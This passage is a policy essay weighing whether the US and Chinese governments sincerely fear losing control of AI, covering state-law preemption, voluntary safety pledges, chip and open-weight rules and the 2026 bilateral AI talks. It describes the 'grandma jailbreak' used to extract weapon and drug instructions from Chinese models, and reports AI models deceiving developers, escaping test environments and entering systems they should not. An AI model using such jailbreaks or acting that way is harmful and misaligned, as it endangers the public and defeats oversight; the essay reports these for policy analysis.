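- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out these steps and stresses that none of them is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. No court had settled the matter by the end of November.

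The pressure may work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law, which dealt with AI systems that discriminate in decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the commission's July proposal targeted a law the state had already repealed.

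Colorado's law had little to do with loss of control, so an administration could dislike it and still fear runaway AI. It could also believe, as many companies do, that one national rule would be better than fifty state rules. But a lawsuit can only strike down a state's rule. If the campaign overturned SB 53 before a federal reporting requirement existed, the federal government would have removed the main American law that requires developers to report models that deceive them. A sincere government that wanted uniform rules could easily avoid this by exempting state reporting requirements of this kind until it had its own.

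### Promises in place of rules

Companies in both countries have made voluntary safety promises, and governments have helped arrange most of them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarizes them as three outcomes that companies should achieve: managing severe risks, holding themselves accountable and being open about their methods. Each signatory was to publish a safety plan with thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit of February 2025, and was not to build or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

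Three Chinese companies signed the commitments: Zhipu (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2), MiniMax and 01.AI. As of 2025 none of them had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, which calls compliance elsewhere "patchy". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did publish plans, though China Media Project says many frontier developers have since abandoned promises they made at international summits. SB 53 now gives some legal force to the largest American developers' duty to publish a plan and follow it, but Chinese companies have no equivalent duty at home.

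Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed their own pledge in December 2024. It was organized by an industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to AI Frontiers, the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul text. CnAISDA reissued it in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then the most famous AI company in China, did not sign the new version. Since signing imposed no burden, its absence could mean indifference or a reluctance to promise what it wouldn't do. It does show that the government either could not or did not care to make DeepSeek sign.

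The American counterpart is the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The one-page accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) notes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

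The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems, according to Basu. This is a good argument for regulating the companies, because a promise of self-policing is worth less when the people who hear the warnings also have a product to ship. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), had joined other nonprofits in telling Senate leaders that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and asking for mandatory standards and independent audits. These groups campaign for regulation, but their complaint is hard to dismiss because the public has learned of such incidents largely from the companies themselves and from leaks.

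### What the jailbreak tests can show

Another way to judge China's rules is to test the products that have passed through them. In late 2025 China Media Project tried to "jailbreak" DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, meaning to trick them into giving answers their makers had trained them to refuse. In one trick, the "grandma jailbreak", the user asks for the forbidden information as a bedtime story from a beloved grandmother. In English, both models gave instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax, napalm and several explosives and weapons.

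This took about five minutes. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and it terminated the testers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical papers that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. The company said an additional "risk control system" dealt with this, but the testers used DeepSeek's website, where that system should have been running.

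The testers worked informally and did not report a success rate over a fixed set of prompts, so their work doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models were. The American testing center had made a more systematic comparison that September. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The weakness therefore seems real, and the center's July 2026 results on GLM-5.2 suggest that it had not disappeared.

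China Media Project asks why a country so devoted to regulating AI does worse on this than one with so little regulation. China's approval rules are probably part of the reason, because developers work hardest on the questions most likely to get their applications rejected, and those are about politics, in Chinese. Weak enforcement may also contribute. The same article describes a self-driving test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had several standards for such vehicles.

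All these tests concern misuse. A developer could fix every jailbreak and still have a model that hides its abilities from testers, and a model that gives harmful recipes to anyone who asks might still shut down when its operator told it to. The results have some bearing on control, because a company that can't make its model refuse reliably has reason to doubt that the model would follow a rule against copying itself. The company would have to test for that directly, which neither Beijing nor Washington requires.

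## Do policies on chips and open models contradict the warnings?

Both governments are helping their companies build more powerful AI, but this on its own is poor evidence that their warnings are insincere, because a government that fears losing control of AI may still race if it trusts its rival less than itself. A better test is whether a government takes easy precautions that would not slow it down. Both governments have passed up some of these in their policies on chips and open models.

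### Two frightened governments

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers here are invented. Each government counts losing control of AI as a loss of 100 points, whichever country's system escapes. The chance of this is zero if both hold back, 30% if one races and 40% if both do. A country that races alone also gains 40 points from its lead, and the other country loses 40.

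If only the United States races, it gains 40 points from its lead but loses 30 to the risk of disaster, so it ends up with 10. China loses 40 for coming second and 30 for the risk, a total of 70. If both race, neither leads and each loses 40 to the risk. The American result comes first in the table.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −70, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, −70 | −40, −40 |

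If China holds back, the United States does better by racing (10 instead of 0). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (−40 instead of −70). China faces the same choice, so both race and both get −40, although they could have had 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments could therefore warn sincerely about loss of control and still race.

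A government that thought the danger was imaginary would race too, because it would consider only the 40 points for leading and the 40 for coming second. An observer who sees a country racing therefore learns nothing about whether its government is afraid.

Now suppose the lead is worth only 20 points, perhaps because a rival can copy new models within months. A country that races alone gets −10 and the one left behind gets −50. The United States now prefers to hold back if China does (0 instead of −10), but it still prefers to race if China races (−40 instead of −50). Restraint is therefore stable only if each side trusts the other. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States expects −50(1 − *p*) from holding back and −10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) from racing. These are equal when *p* is one half, so Washington should hold back only if it thinks Beijing is more likely than not to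 do the same. Greater fear of losing control has the same effect. If the lead is still worth 40 but both governments count losing control as a loss of 200, restraint is again stable at the same level of trust.

Unlike racing, refusing a minor precaution is evidence against a government's sincerity. Suppose a government counts the burden of a safety test as a loss of one point, and the test cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points without slowing anyone down. If the government counts disaster as a loss of 100 points, the test reduces its expected loss by five points, whatever its rival does. If it doesn't believe in the danger, it loses one point and gains nothing. Refusal isn't proof of insincerity, because officials may doubt that the test works or fear that it would lead to heavier rules.

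### The reasons Washington gave for its chip rules

A government might restrict chip exports because it wants fewer countries to be able to build runaway AI, or only because it wants to hold back its rival. The official reasons for the controls can help distinguish these motives.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking tools, as set out in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Officials said at the time that China could use the chips to develop weapons, improve military planning and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. When the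 administration tightened the rules in October 2023, BIS again described the chips as "critical for military advantage". Less than two weeks later Biden signed the order that listed evasion of human control among the dangers of AI, but his administration did not give that danger as a reason for controlling chips.

Biden's last big chip rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The White House said that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and run mass surveillance. These are all forms of misuse, but the rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, which would have helped the government know where copies were. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule, saying it would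 stifle innovation and offend friendly countries by placing them in a second tier.

Trump's policy on selling chips to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April his administration began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, because of the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The administration reversed this in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. In December Trump went further, saying Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure Commerce uses in its rules. The government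 would take 25%, and Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

Selling chips to China for revenue is hard to reconcile with sincere concern about losing control of AI, because the sales help a second country compete in the AI race. The sales don't fit a strict policy of dominance either, since they narrow the American lead. Lutnick offers the best defense, although it is unrelated to keeping AI under control. He argues that if Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, China's own chipmakers may grow more slowly, and Washington can threaten to cut off supplies later.

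Commerce set conditions on H200 sales to China, covering matters such as volume, testing of the chips and checks on who would use them. As a further precaution, it could have asked buyers to test large models for deception or self-copying before releasing them. Some buyers would have lied, and others might have refused to buy. But China was not entitled to these chips, and American companies would have lost nothing except perhaps a few sales.

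### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 Commerce tightened its controls again, this time on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import American chips could often use them over the internet, for example in a data center in Malaysia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then the former chief executive of Nvidia.

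Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provided this much had 90 days to get a license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. That is about 760 H200 chips, which would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's reporting rule, so the limit applies to far more than frontier training.

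The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on to others. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the computing power could support weapons programs, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The list does not include loss of control. The accompanying press release from BIS (2026) adds that the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology". The limit depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so Chinese laboratories need a license and American companies are exempt, regardless of whether they test their models for deception.

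Commerce used the same rule to formally remove the diffusion rule, including the government's only general export category written for the weights of AI models. It did this after a year in which several American models had broken out of their test environments. The government can still act against a particular model by letter, as it did against Anthropic in June. Keeping the category for the most powerful models would probably have had little effect on American companies that already guard their weights closely.

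### More computing power for both sides

Biden and Trump disagreed about the danger, but both supported building data centers. In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for very large ones. Developers who built there would have had to evaluate the national security implications of their models. On his first full day in office, Trump stood beside the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers. That July he replaced Biden's order with one that kept the offer of federal land but dropped the evaluation requirement.

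This is the closest either country has come to the easy precaution in the example. Both presidents wanted to build quickly, and Biden added a testing requirement that would have delayed construction little, if at all. Trump's decision to drop it is better evidence of how seriously he took the risks of AI than Stargate is. But Biden's requirement was about national security in general, and his officials might have used the evaluations only to study weapons and hacking.

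China also wants more computing power. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as part of a trade deal. But when Trump allowed sales of the H20 that summer, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing seems to have wanted to be free to buy American technology without depending on it as much as Lutnick hoped.

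A frightened government that is behind in the race would also ask for chips, so none of this shows that China's warnings are false. China's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos looks much like the first version of the game. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, concluded that China needed to develop its own Mythos.

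Chinese officials might reply that chip controls also raise the danger. A country with few chips can't easily serve foreign customers from its own data centers, so it has an extra reason to publish its models and let customers run them. American policy may be pushing Chinese companies toward the kind of release that is hardest to control.

### What happens after a release

A company can fix or switch off a model that it offers only through an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to the model), but it can't recall weights it has published. Someone can rename a downloaded copy, alter it and build it into another product, and the original developer may never know.

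Safeguards on open models can also be removed cheaply. The Republican chairmen of two House committees reported in November 2026 that stripping them from a leading Chinese open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They added that, according to an American developer, Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

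Publishing a model's weights removes an obstacle to losing control of AI, although it is not itself a loss of control, since a person who downloads the model can still turn off that copy. An AI agent trying to copy itself to another computer would normally have to get its weights past the developer's security. If the weights are on a public website, the agent can download them. Finding and shutting down every copy afterwards would also be very hard.

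Chinese officials know that spreading AI carries risks, and those who presented TC260's latest safety framework warned of hidden backdoors in open-source components. But the State Council, as quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In his Shanghai speech, Xi encouraged "open source and openness" and, under the next heading, called for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Xi's encouragement of open source did not settle the matter, because the Chinese government sees the tension between openness and security and insists on having both.

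### China's export rules

Chinese officials were already looking for a balance. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers could release basic tools after a simple filing and more advanced ones after a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would either be withheld from the public or kept within China. The Reuters report also said that the commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

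On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a license for AI that helps find software flaws.

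In an interview published the same day, the spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The spokesperson also called on countries to deal jointly with the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control (扩散和失控风险). Xinhua published both statements for Chinese readers. The Chinese record is better on this point, because American officials had given no such reason for any of the chip rules described above.

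However, the word *shikong* is ambiguous. Earlier in the interview, the spokesperson used it for AI, biotechnology and solar power together. Solar panels can't act on their own, so in that sentence it probably means that China could lose track of who has its technology. The dangers that the spokesperson described in detail were attacks on infrastructure and government systems, and the spokesperson named "non-state actors or malicious entities" as the threat. An export rule would also be a strange way to prevent loss of control, since a model that escapes inside China is no safer than one that escapes abroad.

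The treatment of open weights is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Access through APIs, websites and apps would need no export license, which makes sense because the company keeps the model. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would need one. The license would be automatic if the Chinese company ran the model on its own overseas cloud, where the spokesperson considered the risks "relatively controllable". By the same reasoning, publishing the weights should be the riskiest choice, yet the ministry offers automatic licenses for open-source releases too, so that companies can export almost as soon as they report. It also promises easier exports to WAICO members.

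Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the notice, while the final rules are pending. They must mainly state who is sending the technology, who will receive it and where, what it is for and how much it is worth. These items don't include any safety test results. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)). The account also said the rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data".

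The Chinese government now has a form that companies must complete before they can publish the weights of certain models. It could add a question about whether the model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself, which Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests for. The question would hardly slow development, because it would apply to finished models. Beijing may still add it, since the public could comment on the draft until November 15, but its omission so far is better evidence against the view that China's warnings reflect real concern than China's spending on chips is.

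The controls give Beijing a way to act later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says they could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting open models flow while showing that it can stop them. Beijing could use that power if it came to fear a particular model, or if it wanted to put pressure on foreign customers.

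### The case for openness

A government that takes loss of control seriously could still support open weights. If only two or three companies hold the best models, those companies, or the governments that can give them orders, gain great power over everyone else. Open models spread that power. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June 2026 on Washington's orders, its customers lost access overnight, but nobody could have cut off people running an open model that way.

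Open models also help defenders. A hospital or a small country can use one to look for flaws in its own software without asking an American company for access. Researchers can search an open model's inner workings for signs of deception, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed one. The American testing center could examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without the company's permission because the weights were public.

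These advantages are real, but attackers get the same tools on the same day. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. An attacker needs only one important flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. Loss of control adds another difficulty, because some of the benefit of outside study comes after release, when a model found to be dangerous can no longer be recalled.

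The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that someone has already tested. It gives little reason to skip the tests, since people who later download the model would lose nothing from a few weeks of checking. A government that valued openness but worried about losing control of AI would probably choose something like the experts' three tiers.

### Washington wants open models too

The American record on open weights is similar. Biden's 2023 order acknowledged that publishing a powerful model's weights could bring large benefits but also let people remove its safeguards. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict such releases and recommended monitoring them. Trump's 2025 Action Plan dropped this balance and called for "leading open models founded on American values". It let developers decide whether to publish and told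 the government to create a supportive environment for open models. By September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones was moving through Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The House chairmen's report, published on November 20, shows how American politicians think about the danger. Investigators looked at why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. They found the models cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the companies used them for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

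The chairmen explain well why open weights are hard to take back. They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks, and point out that a downloaded model is harder to trace than hardware. But their main worries are dependence on China, cyberattacks and the theft of American technology. Their finding closest to loss of control is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, which they discuss mainly as a problem with developers who "answer to Beijing".

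The first group of recommendations in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) is headed "Build the American Alternative". The investigation also covered whether American strategy gives companies a good alternative to expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. An American open model would be less likely to carry Chinese propaganda or a Chinese backdoor. But it would be as impossible to recall as a Chinese one, and anyone could strip its safeguards for a similar price. The title also accuses China of trying to get customers addicted to its technology, the strategy Lutnick had recommended for American chips sixteen months earlier.

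Most of these policies fit the development-first reading, though the chip sales fit it only in part. The concern reading can be reconciled with the race for chips and computing power. It is hardest to reconcile with cases where officials left out a safety test that would have required little sacrifice.

| Policy | Concern reading | Leadership reading | Development-first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
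| US chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | Possible, but the official reasons were military | Says little | Fits: protects the US lead |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Partly fits: covered model weights | Fits: tied access to chips to American rules | Mixed: protected the lead but limited sales |
| H20 and H200 sales | Poor fit: helps a rival race, with no safety tests | Fits if dependence on US chips brings influence | Mixed: brings revenue but narrows the lead |
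| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Weak fit: ignores how safely customers work | Partly fits: puts pressure on third countries | Fits: protects the lead |
| US data center build-out | Possible in a race, but dropping the evaluations counts against it | Says little | Fits |
| US support for open models | Poor fit without tests before release | Fits: spreads American technology | Fits |
| China's requests for looser chip controls | Possible in a race | Fits: presents the US as blocking access | Fits |
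| China's spending on chips and computing | Possible in a race | Partly fits: gives China more to offer partners | Fits |
| China's support for open weights | Poor fit without tests before release | Fits: wins users abroad | Fits |
| China's draft export controls, 2026 | Mixed: officials cite loss of control but make open releases easy | Fits: favors WAICO members | Fits: leaves most exports free |

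## What do the 2026 US–China talks on AI add?

The 2026 US–China talks add modest evidence that both governments worry about AI incidents, since they agreed to a channel for warning each other about them. The talks show much less about loss of control in particular. Nothing announced so far requires either government to admit inspectors, delay a model or spend much money, and the most ambitious pledge appears only in the American account.

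### From Geneva to a bank in Manhattan

The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) could mislead readers into thinking the two countries had never held talks on AI before that September. The commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in the article said only that they had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI, as Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed before Biden left office. Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024, and both governments included it in their official accounts of that meeting.

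Diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the subject moved to the officials who negotiate tariffs. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". If a Chinese official said this about WAICO, it would be strong evidence for the leadership reading, so Bessent's statement should count as the same kind of evidence about Washington.

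On September 20 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips were not up for discussion, although Beijing had long wanted to revisit them.

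The trade setting makes the results harder to interpret, because a government can agree to something it cares little about to keep the other side friendly on tariffs. The summit that produced the AI agreement also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

China did not immediately confirm the incident channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes the Manhattan talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Stanciuc noted that the report did not address the American proposal. But on September 21 Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

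Even after Trump and Xi met in Washington, an agreement on AI seemed doubtful, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal one. Late that night the White House announced the channel and a new dialogue, and China published its own list of results the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are almost the same. They differ in the names and one preposition, and the officials' accompanying remarks also differ.

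| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| New dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Preventing misuse and abuse of AI together | Not in the lines announcing the dialogue | Agreed, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi |
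| Sharing ways to test models before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence". The announcement came a few days before Trump ordered his own agencies to use the term. But the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have agreed only to let the Americans use their own word.

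Neither government's text mentions loss of control. Wang Yi's summary came closest to naming a danger. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which refers to harmful use by people. However, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), a Chinese-language report from before the summit, says the planned talks were meant to reach a common view of major risks such as runaway agents (失控智能體). Negotiators may therefore have discussed loss of control without writing it down.

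### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

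Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026, Guangming Online version), does not mention any such pledge. It covers fentanyl, online fraud, Taiwan and a plan to write an action plan, but not military AI or the incident channel. In November 2024, by contrast, China confirmed the nuclear statement straight away.

Bessent could still be right, since he announced the incident line in September, five days before Beijing confirmed it. But the White House's claim about the name "super intelligence" has held up less well. Bessent's word is therefore decent evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but weaker evidence that Xi made a promise.

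The pledge covers many more decisions than the one from 2024, but it is also looser. It requires only that a human be "involved", whereas Biden and Xi wanted human *control* over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who spends a few seconds approving an AI-generated list of targets is involved. Bessent also moved between "any" military decision and "major" ones, a difference that would matter a great deal to a commander. And either government could make this pledge, like the nuclear statement, without fearing that AI would resist its operators.

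In Xinhua's report, Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation "in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence". In these quotations, Xi sounds worried about AI, while Trump sounds ready to sell it alongside farm products and energy.

But Xinhua chose both of them, and the contrast suits Beijing. Nine days earlier, in a speech in New York, Bessent had said something much like Xi's line. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Xi repeated the formula China has used since 2023, not the warning about loss of control he had given in Shanghai in July.

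### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that no date had been set. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, the caption to an opinion article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for November (Abiri, 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but that conversation produced no published agenda or list of participants.

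There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. Bessent said in his New York speech that the two governments were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

Those gaps matter because recent incidents are hard to classify. EconoTimes notes that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's records. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident. The victim was in a third country and the damage was small, but the model entered a system it should not have, and the next one might do so in China. In a Bulletin of the Atomic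 Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. Reuters expects them to deal with unresolved tariff issues, and neither government has announced that AI will be on the agenda.

### Why would Trump's government offer this?

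Bessent made his proposal two days before Trump ridiculed fears of AI at the United Nations. During the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Earlier that month, he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

An offer that conflicts with a leader's public position can reveal more than a speech that agrees with it. Officials who only wanted to look confident would have had no reason to tell China's negotiators that American AI might cause an emergency. A political opponent could also quote the proposal against the president, as an admission that AI could go badly wrong in the United States. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would probably not have made the offer.

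The clash is smaller than it looks, though, because a phone line between two capitals is not the international control that Trump rejected at the UN. Bessent also had more ordinary dangers in mind. In May he had described the Treasury's work with the eleven largest American banks to patch flaws that models like Anthropic's Mythos could find. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans planned to talk to China about AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. A Treasury secretary worried about the banks would want to know quickly whether a break-in from China was an attack, a crime or a test gone wrong, even if he did not believe that AI could permanently escape human control.

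The offer may also reflect a divided administration. Reuters reports that Bessent had said he and Lutnick differed on chip restrictions, though he later played this down. If the Treasury was worried and the president wasn't, the offer is evidence of the Treasury's views rather than the president's. But Bessent insists that he began the dialogue on Trump's instructions, and the White House included the result in its fact sheet. Trump therefore at least allowed it, though he may have thought it harmless.

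The offer's value as evidence that Trump is worried depends mostly on whether he approved the idea or merely failed to stop it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a president who feared AI incidents had a 40% chance of approving such an offer, and one who didn't had a 10% chance. An observer who began at even odds should now think it 80% likely that the president is worried. But if an anxious Treasury could persuade an unworried president 25% of the time, because the offer requires so little of him, the figure falls to about 62%.

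Public pressure is another possible motive. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that month that they were slowing AI development, and in the week of the summit OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats. If the president wanted to respond to public alarm without regulating anyone, the talks were one of the easiest ways to do it.

### What would each side have to give up?

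The channel would need a few officials and some secure equipment, which would cost either country very little, and it provides for no inspection. The military pledge is the only item that sounds like restraint, but no one outside an army's command can easily check whether a human made a decision, and the pledge would not slow the development of any model. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. A few days before that, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of preaching cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

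The remaining item, disclosure, could hurt a government because reporting a serious incident reveals what its companies' models can do and how badly those companies guard them. The burden would probably fall more heavily on China. American developers have already published many of their own failures, so Washington would often be giving Beijing public information, while it would learn about Chinese incidents that might otherwise stay secret. The American offer is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it first seems, and China's acceptance is slightly stronger evidence. But without a definition of a reportable incident, either government can decide that it has had none.

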